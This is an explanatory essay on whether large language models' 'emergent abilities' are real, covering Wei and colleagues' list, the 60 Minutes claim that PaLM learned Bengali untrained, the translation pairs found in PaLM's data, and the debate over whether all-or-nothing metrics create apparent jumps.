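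The 51 MMLU subjects are the weakest part of the list. Wei counted 7 as emerging in Chinchilla at 7 billion parameters and 44 at 70 billion. There is no Chinchilla model between those two sizes, and the larger one used 66 times as much compute. The subjects are also hardly separate abilities. The list counts high school American, European and world history as three, and one general improvement in answering exam questions could explain most of the 44. In the paper, Wei and colleagues had put MMLU in three lines of a table.

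The seven tasks from individual papers include four- and five-digit arithmetic, which GPT-3 mostly got wrong. This counts as emergent because even 9% accuracy is well above chance on such problems. Some of the 12 "prompting strategies" go beyond prompting, since instruction tuning and training a model to write intermediate steps both change its parameters. The 137 entries are therefore test results and techniques, some of them overlapping, so the total doesn't measure how many separate abilities models suddenly gained or show that abilities usually appear suddenly.

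### From "implies" to "raises the question"

Wei and colleagues softened their claim about what further scaling could do. In the June 2022 abstract, they wrote that emergence "implies" that more scaling could further expand what language models can do. In the journal version, they wrote only that it "raises the question" of whether more scaling could potentially do so. Google's page for the paper uses a third wording, "suggests". The preprint's listing still has "implies", even though they revised the preprint in October 2022.

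The early text also contained a prediction that further scaling "will likely endow" even larger models with new emergent abilities. TechTalks quoted that sentence in full in its August 2022 article *AI scientists are studying the “emergent” abilities of large language models*. By November, Wei and Tay (2022) were instead asking, in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* on Google's research blog, whether further scaling "will potentially endow" larger models with new abilities. But on the website with the list of 137, Wei wrote that more scaling "would unlock even more emergent abilities" and called the idea super exciting.

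The evidence partly supports expecting new abilities from larger models. PaLM managed 42 BIG-bench tasks that earlier models had failed, so it is reasonable to expect a still larger model to manage more. But PaLM's two smaller versions, both smaller than GPT-3, could already do 17 of these tasks, so scale can't explain PaLM's advantage on them. Only the largest version could do the other 25. The 45 tasks on which every model performed at chance are ambiguous evidence. Wei and colleagues called such tasks prime candidates for future emergence, but warned that some abilities may never emerge and others may appear and then stop improving.

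### Institutions and the trade press

The authors' own posts and the trade press first brought the claim to a wider audience, before magazines and television took it up in 2023. Much of this early coverage was accurate. *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a September 2022 article by Wei and Rishi Bommasani for Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), correctly explained that the paper brought together other people's results. TechTalks interviewed Bommasani and included some real doubts, such as whether a model that gives correct answers has learned the knowledge behind them. The Decoder's *Google explores emergent abilities in large AI models* said that scale wasn't the only factor and that nobody had yet conclusively explained the jumps.

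All four pieces, including the one on Google's blog, left out the discussion of scoring, so their readers wouldn't learn that exact match can hide gradual gains, or that the loss on six of the tasks had been improving before the scores moved. Co-authors of the paper wrote two of the four, so the omission wasn't only due to journalists skipping the appendix. Wei and Tay wrote that "no model showed smooth improvement" on the three tasks they illustrated, one of which was arithmetic. This was true of the scores, but the paper's appendix showed the small models' loss falling on BIG-bench's modified arithmetic.

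Several details also changed along the way, and most of the changes made the jumps look cleaner or broader than they were:

- Wei and Tay described GPT-3's performance on multi-digit addition as roughly random from 100 million to 13 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter model got more than half of OpenAI's two-digit sums right, and the paper's own table has three-digit addition appearing at that size.
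- Stanford HAI put the threshold for chain-of-thought prompting at 10²² operations, a tenth of the figure in the paper.
- TechTalks reported that the researchers had "tested" several families of models, which makes a survey sound like a new experiment.
- The Decoder reported that GPT-3 had not beaten chance on one-shot prompts, those with a single solved example. The paper makes this claim only about Word in Context. With one example, GPT-3 got nearly all two-digit additions right.

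Readers who worried about AI risk also noticed the paper by Wei and colleagues. A user of the forum LessWrong who had long argued against the idea that AI would suddenly become generally intelligent posted the abstract and called the paper "strong evidence" that language models often have surprising jumps in capabilities. The paper's curves do show surprising jumps in scores, but whether these reflect jumps in capability depends on how the tasks were scored, which most of the coverage did not discuss.

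Academic attention came more slowly. The emergent abilities paper had 74 citations on Google Scholar when Zavrel (2023) added it on March 7, 2023, to *Must read*, a ranking of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2022. The paper that introduced PaLM had 452 in the same ranking.

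## Google's Bengali claim on 60 Minutes

The idea of emergent abilities reached the general public in the spring of 2023, through a Quanta Magazine feature on March 16 and a television program in April. The Quanta feature quoted five researchers, at least four of whom had worked on the studies it described. Ethan Dyer had helped organize BIG-bench, Rishi Bommasani and Yi Tay had co-written the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, and Deep Ganguli was first author on Anthropic's paper about predictable loss and unpredictable skills.

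The article presented unpredictability as a fact that researchers were now racing to explain. It said, without giving evidence, that unpredictability seems to increase with scale. It also put the number of emergent abilities in the hundreds, although even Wei's generous list had only 137. Ganguli concluded that nobody could tell where a capacity for harm would arise or whether it would arise smoothly. The example was a test of social bias on which larger models "abruptly become more biased." But Ganguli said that telling a model not to rely on stereotypes made it less biased, so the results depended on the prompt as well as on size.

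In one of the article's examples, a DeepMind engineer persuaded ChatGPT to imitate a Linux terminal, a text window for typing commands to a computer, and gave it a short program to run that lists the first ten prime numbers. It gave the answer faster than a real Linux machine. ChatGPT could only produce text at the time, so it was predicting the program's output rather than running the program. The article said researchers had no reason to expect a convincing imitation from a model built to predict text, but the web is full of terminal sessions copied into manuals and forum posts, and lists of prime numbers are easy to find there too. The example shows that an ability surprised people, but without a smaller model for comparison, it isn't evidence that the ability came from scale.

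The main doubts came from Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, who offered two explanations for emergence. Larger models might gain something fundamentally new, or they might be learning heuristics, useful statistical shortcuts that models with fewer parameters or worse data can't learn. Pavlick said nobody could tell which was right without knowing more about how the models work internally. Both explanations assume that large models can do something small ones can't. The article mentioned that the wording and format of a question affect the result, but it left out the possibility that exact-match scoring hides gradual progress, which Wei and colleagues had discussed in their paper.

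### The broadcast

On April 16, the CBS program *60 Minutes* broadcast a report on Google by the correspondent Scott Pelley. According to the CBS News transcript, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, Pelley called emergent properties the most mysterious issue in AI and said some systems were teaching themselves skills nobody expected them to have. As an example, he said a Google program had adapted on its own to prompts in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know."

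James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, then said that with a small amount of prompting in Bengali, "it can now translate all of Bengali." He added that Google was now trying to reach a thousand languages. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, next said that people in the field call an aspect of these systems a "black box" because they can't fully tell why a system gave a certain answer or got something wrong.

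The passage lasts a little over a minute. Rev's *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript*, which separates the narration from the interviews, shows that the sentence about training was part of the voice-over and that no one from Google says it on screen. CBS also didn't include the question that Pichai was answering. He talks about explaining a model's answers, which is hard for any large neural network, and doesn't mention Bengali. But because his remarks come straight after Manyika's, they sound like an admission that Google couldn't explain how its program had learned a language.

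On the broadcast, "emergent" was no longer connected to scale. Nobody compared a small model with a large one or mentioned a jump in ability. Pelley used the word for skills that a system unexpectedly teaches itself. About a minute and a half later, Pichai used it differently, contrasting people who think these algorithms just repeat what is online with people who see emergent properties in them, such as creativity, reasoning and planning. Virtualization Review (2023) nevertheless connected the broadcast to the paper by Wei and colleagues, which it dated to August 2020, two years too early.

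### The Bengali in PaLM's training data

Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out on Twitter that the program had learned from Bengali text. Mitchell had co-led Google's AI ethics team until Google fired her in 2021. A CBS spokesperson confirmed to The Daily Beast that the program was PaLM, and a datasheet in Google's paper on PaLM lists Bengali among the languages in the training data.

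The datasheet settles the matter because a prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, and a few lines of Bengali can't contain the vocabulary and grammar needed to answer questions on other subjects. PaLM must have learned those during training. Mitchell wrote in a tweet quoted by BuzzFeed News that a model trained on Bengali will "quite easily slide into what it knows of Bengali" when someone prompts it in the language.

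BuzzFeed News and TweakTown give Bengali's share of PaLM's training data as 0.026%, while some other press reports gave 0.006%. The Daily Beast's count of roughly 194 million Bengali tokens, taken from the datasheet, confirms the higher figure. The training data totaled 780 billion tokens, so 0.026% would be about 203 million tokens and 0.006% about 47 million. The difference between 194 million and 203 million disappears if the percentage excludes computer code, which made up 5% of the data.

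Bengali made up only 0.026% of PaLM's training data, but that was still 194 million tokens. Even if the average Bengali word took up four tokens, that would be about as much text as 480 novels of 100,000 words each.

Pelley's sentence was therefore false, even if nobody at Google set out to teach PaLM Bengali and the language was just part of the training text. PaLM learned English from unlabeled text in the same way, and nobody would say it was not trained to know English. The *60 Minutes* Twitter account made the claim even more plainly, in a post that Futurism reproduced, saying that an AI program had spoken "a foreign language it was never trained to know."

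The error seems to have started with CBS, though Google's publicity had come close to making it. In 2022, Google's *Understanding the world through language* credited PaLM with answering questions "in new languages with very little additional training data." A reader could easily take "new" to mean that PaLM had not been trained on those languages before. There is no evidence that CBS relied on this sentence, but a journalist could have got the wrong idea from it.

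### Pichai's narrower claim in 2022

Pichai (2022) had presented the same ability more carefully at Google's developer conference the year before the broadcast. The demonstrators gave PaLM two sample questions in Bengali, each with an answer in both Bengali and English, and then asked it new ones. PaLM correctly named the national song of Bangladesh. Pichai said this was not that surprising because you would expect that content to exist in Bengali, a remark that makes sense only if PaLM had read Bengali text.

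The second question was about popular pizza toppings in New York City, a subject that probably has much less written about it in Bengali. PaLM answered this correctly in Bengali too. It may have had to express facts it had learned mostly from English in another language, which is a more interesting ability than the one CBS described.

Pichai said the demonstration was impressive because PaLM "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English." Parallel sentences are sentences paired with their translations, and developers usually train translation systems on millions of them. He also said nobody had explicitly taught PaLM to answer questions or translate.

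In the same speech, Pichai announced 24 new languages for Google Translate, using a method that learns to translate a language without any direct translations of it. Google had designed this system, which was separate from PaLM, to work that way. Anyone who confused the two announcements could easily have concluded that PaLM had learned new languages by itself.

After the broadcast, Google returned to the narrower claim. Its spokesperson Jason Post told BuzzFeed News that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. Post said that PaLM had learned to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but had not been trained to translate, answer questions or carry information from one language to another. He said it had learned these "emergent capabilities on its own."

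This is a fair account of what Google's executives had said on air, and it answers part of the criticism. The Daily Beast went further than Mitchell's evidence allowed when it wrote that the program hadn't taught itself a new skill. The datasheet shows that PaLM learned from Bengali text, but not where the ability to translate came from, because a model can learn from text in two languages without being trained on translations between them.

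But whether Post's "on its own" is accurate depends on what was in the text. If a web page gives a sentence in English followed by the same sentence in Bengali, a model that learns to predict the second from the first is learning to translate, even if nobody labeled the page as a translation exercise.

### Thirty million translations

A month after the broadcast, *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) showed that PaLM's training data contained many such pages. The team searched for text that combined English with any of 44 other languages. They had access to the data because Cherry and Foster worked at Google.

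They divided the training text into passages of up to 2,048 tokens, each a whole document or part of one. A program then labeled the language of every token. They classified a passage as bilingual if it had a run of at least ten English tokens and a run of at least five in another language. For Chinese, Japanese and Korean, they counted characters instead.

Next, they searched the bilingual passages for translations. A second program converted each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so a sentence and its translation should get similar lists. The team matched each sentence in the passage's less common language with the closest sentence in the other. They kept a pair if the two sentences were similar enough and passed other checks, including that neither was more than twice as long as the other.

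They found more than 30 million pairs. About 1.4% of all passages were bilingual, and 0.34% contained at least one translated sentence. All 44 languages had thousands of pairs with English:

| Language | Passages in that language only | Bilingual passages | Passages with translations | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 109,994,921 | 6,743,637 | 1,929,032 | 6,618,381 |
| Hindi | 1,356,198 | 250,512 | 42,737 | 121,092 |
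| Bengali | 826,933 | 64,012 | 16,138 | 43,046 |
| Gujarati | 146,990 | 5,662 | 1,514 | 5,333 |

The 43,046 Bengali pairs contradict Pichai's statement that PaLM's training data contained none. Some are probably mistakes. Briakou and colleagues read through a sample of bilingual passages only for French, and they warn that their tools may be less accurate for languages with less text. A translation system trained on the French pairs did almost as well as one trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection. The team did not run this test for Bengali, but even if nine out of ten Bengali pairs were wrong, more than 4,000 real ones would remain. The pairs got into the data by accident, and Pichai may well not have known about them in 2022.

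It is harder to say whether PaLM needed those pairs. Briakou and colleagues trained smaller models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on samples of PaLM's data. They then trained the same models again after replacing passages that contained translations, about 0.5% of the training examples, with other bilingual text. They scored the models' translations into English with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation.

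Removing a tiny part of the training data lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's average score from 12.5 to 5.1 when it translated from French, German, Spanish and Italian into English without examples in its prompt. Most of the small model's modest ability therefore came from that data. The larger model did nearly as well without it, with its score falling only from 24.0 to 22.2.

This partly supports Google. If the trend continues up to PaLM's 540 billion parameters, PaLM could have learned much of its translation ability from untranslated text. But Briakou and colleagues didn't test a model that large. Their filters also missed some translations, and a larger model may be better at learning from those few. For the group of 29 languages that includes Bengali, the smallest model could hardly translate, with or without the pairs. The experiment therefore can't show how much of PaLM's Bengali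 translation ability depended on the 43,046 pairs.

Post's claim was too strong. PaLM's developers never trained it on translation as a separate task, but its training data included translations. Researchers who call an ability emergent only if nothing in the training data could have taught it would have to exclude this one, at least until someone trains a full-size model without the translation pairs.

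### "All of Bengali"

Manyika's claim is more ambiguous than Pelley's. It could mean that PaLM was able to attempt any Bengali sentence or that it translated the whole language well. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how anyone had tested it. Neither Manyika nor CBS answered these questions for viewers.

Briakou and colleagues provided a limited test of Google's claim by evaluating PaLM on 1,012 Wikipedia sentences that people had translated into 44 languages. With five examples in the prompt, PaLM scored 35.4 BLEU from Bengali into English, compared with 40.2 from Hindi and 47.2 from French. It could clearly translate Bengali, but not as well as languages with more training text. Because the sentences all came from an encyclopedia, the results don't measure how well PaLM would translate poetry, slang or regional dialects.

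Manyika's claim about the effect of "very few amounts of prompting" had better support. Briakou and colleagues asked PaLM to translate from English into Bengali without giving it examples. When they labeled both languages with their English names, PaLM produced Bengali only two-thirds of the time. When they wrote the label for Bengali in Bengali, it produced Bengali 99.5% of the time, and with five examples it always did. A small change to the prompt had a large effect without changing PaLM's parameters, which fits Mitchell's explanation that prompting brings out what a model has already learned.

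These tests also give a rough idea of how translation improves with scale, which was the original subject of the debate. With five examples, the average score for translating Bengali and the other languages in its group into English was 0.8 with 1 billion parameters, 6.6 with 8 billion and 35.4 with PaLM's 540 billion. But the smaller models were also trained on much less text, and PaLM has almost 70 times as many parameters as the next largest. We can't tell from three such different models whether translation improved steadily or jumped at some point.

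### Mystery and accountability

Bender's main objection, made in a blog post and in comments to BuzzFeed News, was that technology executives make their products harder to regulate when they describe them as having mysterious emergent properties. People start to think of the system as an independent being whose behavior nobody could have foreseen. Companies can then "displace that accountability" to the system, although they chose its training data and decided to release it.

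In the broadcast, Pelley asked Pichai why Google had turned a system loose on society without fully understanding it, and Pichai replied that we don't fully understand how a human mind works either. According to AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots*, Bender called this a "rhetorical sleight of hand". Companies don't release human minds as products, so not fully understanding them doesn't justify releasing a poorly understood program.

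The Bengali story supports Bender particularly well because Google had published the information that made it less mysterious. Bjarnason (2023), in *Google CEO peddles #AIhype on CBS 60 minutes*, highlighted Bender's remark that a system's performance will be surprising if you create ignorance about its training data. Outsiders couldn't have counted the translation pairs in PaLM's data, but Google's researchers did, and one of its chief executive's claims turned out to be wrong.

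Still, talk of unpredictability doesn't always help companies avoid scrutiny. Ganguli and colleagues had used it to argue that developers and policymakers should take more care, and Pichai's talk of a black box led Pelley to ask the toughest question in the passage. Bender is right that mystery can serve as an excuse, but that doesn't tell us whether a particular ability was predictable, which has to be checked case by case.

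Mitchell's criticism of Google's motives has less evidence behind it. In tweets quoted by The Daily Beast and BuzzFeed News, she suspected that Google's executives didn't understand how PaLM worked and had an incentive not to, and said that belief in "magic" properties served the company's public relations. That may be true, but the datasheet only shows that the claim was false and doesn't explain why anyone made it.

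Some of the segment's critics also found language models surprising. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute who is not related to Margaret Mitchell, called the segment a case study in how not to cover AI. But in Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It*, she said of the models' abilities, "I don't know how they're doing it." The science writer George Musser took a similar middle position in an interview with Scientific American. He said that one can always trace a model's response back to its training data, but that the model can combine what it has learned in unusual ways.

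### How the story spread

Other outlets repeated the claim and often attributed it to Google's executives instead of CBS's narration. Futurism wrote that Manyika had "admitted" that the AI had somehow learned a language it had not been trained on. Quartz also attributed this to Manyika, who does not mention PaLM's training data in the passage. In *Google's AI shocks engineers by learning new language without human assistance*, International Business Times UK added the claim that engineers were shocked.

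Analytics India Magazine's *Did Google Bard Really Learn Bengali On its Own?* and The Business Standard's *Google AI teaches itself Bangla* went further and attributed Pelley's sentence to Pichai as a direct quotation. Both also said the program was Bard, Google's chatbot, when it was PaLM. The Analytics India Magazine article was mainly about Mitchell's correction.

Asia News Network's *Google's AI apparently learned Bangla without any training* (2023) reduced the prompt in its account to a single English sentence. The article then reported experts' objection that the AI had already been trained on millions of Bengali tokens, but kept its headline.

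CBS did not comment on the record to BuzzFeed News, and its online transcript still has Pelley's sentence without a correction. CBS News' *7/9/2023* (2023) lists the Google report among the segments CBS rebroadcast that July. The interview went viral again in early 2026, during a debate about whether AI might be sentient. According to an AI-written summary at the top of NDTV's *Amid Claims Around Sentient AI, Sundar Pichai's Comment On Models "Unexpected Capabilities" Viral Again* (2026), Pichai had in 2023 highlighted AI's ability to translate Bengali without specific training. Pichai had said something close to that at the 2022 conference, but in the broadcast it was Manyika who talked about Bengali.

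## The argument that jumps come from the choice of metric

Twelve days after the *60 Minutes* broadcast, Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) posted *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which became the best-known objection to emergent abilities. The paper argued that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. Even if a series of models gets steadily better at each token of an answer, an all-or-nothing score can stay near zero and then rise sharply. The BIG-bench team had already found smooth progress underlying some of its breakthroughs. Schaeffer and colleagues turned that observation into a formula and tested its predictions.

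According to Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer had the idea during a lecture on emergent abilities, after noticing that many of the examples appeared only under very specific evaluation methods. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo disputed the two main claims in the earlier literature, that the abilities appear suddenly and that nobody can predict the scale at which they will appear.

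### From one token to a whole answer

The derivation starts with a scaling law. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, for example as

loss = (N ÷ c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model gives to the correct token, so p = exp(−loss). As the loss falls smoothly towards zero, p rises smoothly towards 1.

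Now suppose an answer is L tokens long and gets a point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

Schaeffer and colleagues compare this with token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If the answer has the right length and needs only replacements, the expected number is

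wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p)

The paper's appendix uses ε for the chance of an error but then mistakenly gives the distance as L(1 − ε), which is the number of correct tokens. The main text gives the right formula.

For a five-token answer, the two scores behave very differently:

| Chance of getting each token right | Accuracy on whole answers | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of scoring zero on 100 questions |
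|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.002 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 2.5 | 4% |
| 0.8 | 0.328 | 1 | under 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 0.774 | 0.25 | under 0.1% |

The smallest improvement in p, from 0.8 to 0.95, produces the largest gain in accuracy. Raising p from 0.3 to 0.5 is a bigger improvement and removes one wrong token from the average answer, but accuracy rises by only 3 percentage points.

The last column shows why small tests make the problem worse. A model with p = 0.3 gets about one answer in 400 right, so on a test of 100 questions it will usually score zero and look as if it can't do the task. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a lack of resolution, since the test can only measure accuracy in steps of 1%. They also blame the small number of large models, which leaves wide gaps at the end of the curve where the score rises.

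The accuracy formula assumes that mistakes are independent, meaning that a mistake on one token makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that this is false and that p isn't the same for every token, and they introduce one step in the appendix as an approximation "that would make most mathematicians cry." If mistakes tend to occur together, the scoring rule sharpens the curve less than the formula implies. In the extreme case, where a model gets either all five tokens right or all five wrong, accuracy equals p and the scoring rule doesn't sharpen the curve at all. The formula for wrong tokens doesn't need independence, because the average number of mistakes is the sum of each token's chance of being wrong.

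People often call edit distance a "linear" metric, which can be misleading. It is linear in p, so if p jumped between two models, edit distance would jump too. It isn't a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of model size, as the ReFORM Reading Group's slides, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), point out, though it is often smoother than accuracy.

This is easiest to see when the answer is a single token. Accuracy is then p and the expected number of wrong tokens is 1 − p, so one curve is the other upside down, and changing the metric doesn't make the change any less sharp. But Brando Miranda said in an AIhub interview, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), that the model predicts sharp rises even for one-token answers, because accuracy is an exponential function of the loss. If the loss falls from 5 to 3 to 1, for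 instance, the chance of a right answer goes from 0.7% to 5% to 37%. That's true, but it means the probability of the right answer can itself rise fairly steeply while the loss falls smoothly, without a harsh metric causing the rise.

The scaling law also supports the argument less than it seems to. Kaplan and colleagues found that each doubling in parameters multiplies the loss on general text by about 0.95. At that rate, raising p from 0.3 to 0.8 would take 32 doublings, or about four billion times as many parameters. GPT-3 is less than four doublings larger than the next-largest model in its series. So to explain the jump in addition accuracy, the loss on sums has to fall far faster than the loss on ordinary text. Schaeffer and colleagues say they need the loss only to fall smoothly and predictably, not to follow a particular formula. But the loss can fall smoothly on average over all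 text without falling smoothly on sums, so they had to check this on actual models.

### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues began with arithmetic because it was the most prominent example and anyone could query GPT-3 models through OpenAI's API. They tested the four available sizes (350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters) on multiplying two two-digit numbers and adding two four-digit numbers. Each prompt included two solved examples.

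They then scored the same outputs by accuracy and by token edit distance. On answers of four or five digits, accuracy stayed low for the three smaller models and rose sharply for the largest, while edit distance improved smoothly across all four. Since the outputs were identical, the difference between the two results can only come from the scoring. This is good evidence that the smaller models' near-zero accuracy hid real differences between them.

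The smooth curve across four models is weaker evidence that performance didn't jump. The largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next, and the API didn't offer the 13-billion-parameter model, which was the first to do noticeably better at three-digit addition in OpenAI's original tests. Four widely spaced points can look like a gentle slope even if the real curve has a step. Schaeffer and colleagues list too few large models as one cause of apparent jumps, but having too few can also hide a real jump.

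OpenAI's original scores allow a rough check with more models. If a three-digit sum has three digits to get right and the errors are independent, the chance of getting each digit right is the cube root of the accuracy. That gives 11% to 21% for the six models from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, 44% for the 13-billion-parameter model, and 93% for GPT-3. Treating every answer as four digits long gives 20% to 31%, 54%, and 95%. Either way, the estimate rises by about ten points as the models grow more than fiftyfold to 6.7 billion parameters, then by more than twenty points as they double to 13 billion.

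So p^L explains some of the jump in three-digit addition but leaves much of it unexplained. The check is crude, because the digits of a sum aren't equally hard and GPT-3 often reads several digits as one token. But if three digits make up a single token, the formula explains even less of the jump. The pattern seems to fit a rival explanation by Caballero and colleagues better, which Schaeffer and colleagues also discuss. In that explanation, the loss follows one power law up to some scale and a steeper one after it.

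To increase the resolution of their measurements, they next generated more test problems. Even the smallest model did better than chance on both tasks when they scored it by accuracy. The scores rose smoothly on a logarithmic axis, where the difference between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 is as visible as the difference between 10% and 100%. This undermines the claim that small models lack the ability entirely. There was already a hint of this in OpenAI's test of 2,000 problems, where the smallest model got three of the three-digit additions right. Most people, though, would say that one right answer in several hundred doesn't count as being able to add.

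The most impressive result concerns answer length. The formulas predict that with each extra token in the answer, accuracy should fall by a roughly constant factor and edit distance should grow by a roughly constant amount. Schaeffer and colleagues found approximately this pattern on GPT-3. This tests the formulas more strictly than looking for a smooth curve, because they predict a specific shape. The result also suggests that the false assumption of independence causes limited error on these problems.

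Edit distance is an odd way to measure skill at arithmetic, though. Quanta Magazine's explanation of the paper said that if the right answer is 378, then 376 seems much more accurate than −9.34, but edit distance doesn't measure numerical closeness. If each digit is a token, 999 is four edits away from a correct answer of 1,000, while 1,900 is only one edit away. A model can also improve its edit distance by learning to get the length or the first digit right, neither of which requires much addition. A smooth curve may therefore combine several kinds of progress, including some that have little to do with carrying digits.

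### The BIG-bench metrics

Outsiders couldn't query most of the other models said to have emergent abilities, including PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla, so Schaeffer and colleagues analyzed published results instead. They reasoned that if the abilities were real, jumps should appear under every reasonable metric for the task, whereas jumps caused by the choice of metric should appear mainly under a few harsh ones.

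"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" applied BIG-bench's breakthroughness formula to every combination of task, metric and model family. At most 5 of the 39 metrics showed a possible jump. Because a high score only suggests emergence, the paper also used labels that Wei and colleagues had assigned by hand, and found jumps under 4 metrics. Exact match and the multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the hand-labeled jumps.

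The 92% figure doesn't by itself show that the choice of metric causes jumps. If most BIG-bench tasks used exact match or the multiple-choice grade, most jumps would appear under those two metrics even if the metric had no influence. Schaeffer and colleagues don't give the share of all tasks scored this way, so there is no baseline for the 92%. The 39 metrics are also not equally common. Several measure gender bias and others, such as "targets reached", look as specialized, and a metric that few tasks use has few chances to show a jump.

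Schaeffer and colleagues also argued that with enough combinations of tasks, metrics and models, a few curves will jump by chance. They counted at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, and put the total at around a million combinations. Those numbers multiply to 88,000, and the real total must be lower because no task uses all 40 metrics. The warning is still reasonable, especially for tasks with few questions, but they didn't estimate how many of the reported jumps happened by chance.

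The LaMDA test is more direct because it changes the metric while keeping the task and models the same. BIG-bench had published LaMDA's outputs, so Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore multiple-choice tasks on which its accuracy jumped. The jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score, which depends on the probability given to each option.

Multiple-choice grading also has a threshold, which matters because Wei and colleagues had relied on multiple-choice tasks to argue that scoring couldn't be the whole explanation for the jumps. Suppose a question has two options, and a slightly larger model raises the probability of the correct one from 0.49 to 0.51. The grade goes from 0 to 1, but the squared gap between the probability and 1 falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

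But one such question barely affects a score averaged over hundreds. The average jumps only if the correct option overtakes its rivals on many questions at about the same model size. If those sizes vary widely, the average rises gradually, even with all-or-nothing grading. The sizes could be similar if the questions are about equally hard, but the threshold doesn't by itself explain why they would be.

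Like log-probability, the Brier score can improve even when a model gets no better at choosing answers. For example, on a four-option question, a small model might put 0.97 on a wrong option and 0.01 on each of the others, while a larger model puts 0.28 on the same wrong option and 0.24 on each of the others. The Brier score, summed over the options, improves from 1.92 to 0.77, although both models choose the same wrong answer. A smooth Brier curve therefore rules out a sudden change in the probabilities as a whole, but the models might still start choosing the right answers abruptly.

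### Jumps on demand in image models

In their last experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create jumps instead of removing them. As far as they knew, nobody had reported abrupt new abilities in image models, and they thought this might be because vision researchers use more lenient metrics. So they took small image models that improved smoothly and devised strict metrics to score them.

One family consisted of autoencoders, networks that compress an image through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Schaeffer and colleagues then measured the share of images whose error was below a fixed cutoff. With a suitable cutoff, the larger networks suddenly seemed to gain the ability to reconstruct images.

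They got a similar effect with transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, by giving credit only when the network classified every handwritten character in a sequence correctly. They also tested LeNet, an older image network, on handwritten digits and plotted how often it got every digit right in sets of 6, 8 or 10. The arithmetic is the same as for tokens. A network that gets 80% of single digits right will get ten in a row right about 11% of the time, and one that gets 98% right will do so about 82% of the time.

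Miranda compared making image models jump under an invented score to an intervention, in which a scientist changes one variable to show that it causes an effect. The experiment shows that a metric alone can produce a curve like the famous ones for language models, but not that a metric produced those curves. The researchers were also free to pick whichever cutoff gave the best jump. Because they used image models and an invented score, the experiment demonstrates the mathematics more than it tests language models.

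### When only the whole answer counts

Wei, who compiled the list of 137, gave the best-known reply in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepted that some tasks improve smoothly under another metric but denied that this makes their emergence unimportant. He argued that someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit doesn't help test whether the model can add, and any rule for assigning that credit would be arbitrary.

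Miranda answered that schools do give partial credit. A pupil who forgets to carry a one still gets some marks, and nobody concludes that the pupil can't do mathematics. The comparison isn't quite fair to Wei, because a teacher gives those marks after seeing the working. Edit distance compares only the digits of the final answer, so a lucky guess would get the same credit.

Wei and Schaeffer and colleagues can both be right, because Wei's reply is about what matters and theirs is an argument about what causes the jump. If users need the whole answer to be correct, a model will suddenly become more useful to them even when the underlying improvement is gradual. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute depends on what a metric means for mastery of the task as well as on its mathematical form. In the conference version of their paper, Schaeffer and colleagues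 conceded that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and said they knew of no studies on whether people's own judgments have a threshold.

Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, accepted the mathematics but argued in the Windows on Theory post *Emergent abilities and grokking* that many real tasks still resemble clearing a hurdle. Barak imagined an athlete training to clear a one-meter hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows steadily, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once that height gets close to a meter. Schaeffer and colleagues would measure the height. Barak's comparison with the hurdle applies especially to tasks that involve reasoning, because the model has to get a series of steps right and one mistake can make everything after it wrong.

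If a job takes 50 steps, a model that gets each one right 95% of the time will finish it correctly about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed 61% of the time. This is the same p^L formula, but here the sharp rise comes from the job itself, because a half-finished job is not useful however it is scored. A modest gain in reliability could therefore suddenly make a model worth using, although the calculation is too pessimistic for models that can notice and correct their own mistakes.

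Barak added that people often don't know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts, particularly before anyone has solved it. Addition can be scored digit by digit, but nobody has an equally obvious partial score for finding a new proof or running a business. A developer who could predict a model's loss perfectly might still not know which tasks it could do that a model trained with a tenth of the compute could not.

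The same problem affects dangerous abilities. A commenter on Barnett (2023), a LessWrong post that shared the paper's abstract, pointed out that we might be fine with an AI that could design up to 90% of a pathogen and dead if it could design all of it. The commenter still found the paper hopeful because a continuous measure that tracked such an ability could provide a warning, although finding one is difficult.

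### Jumps under partial credit

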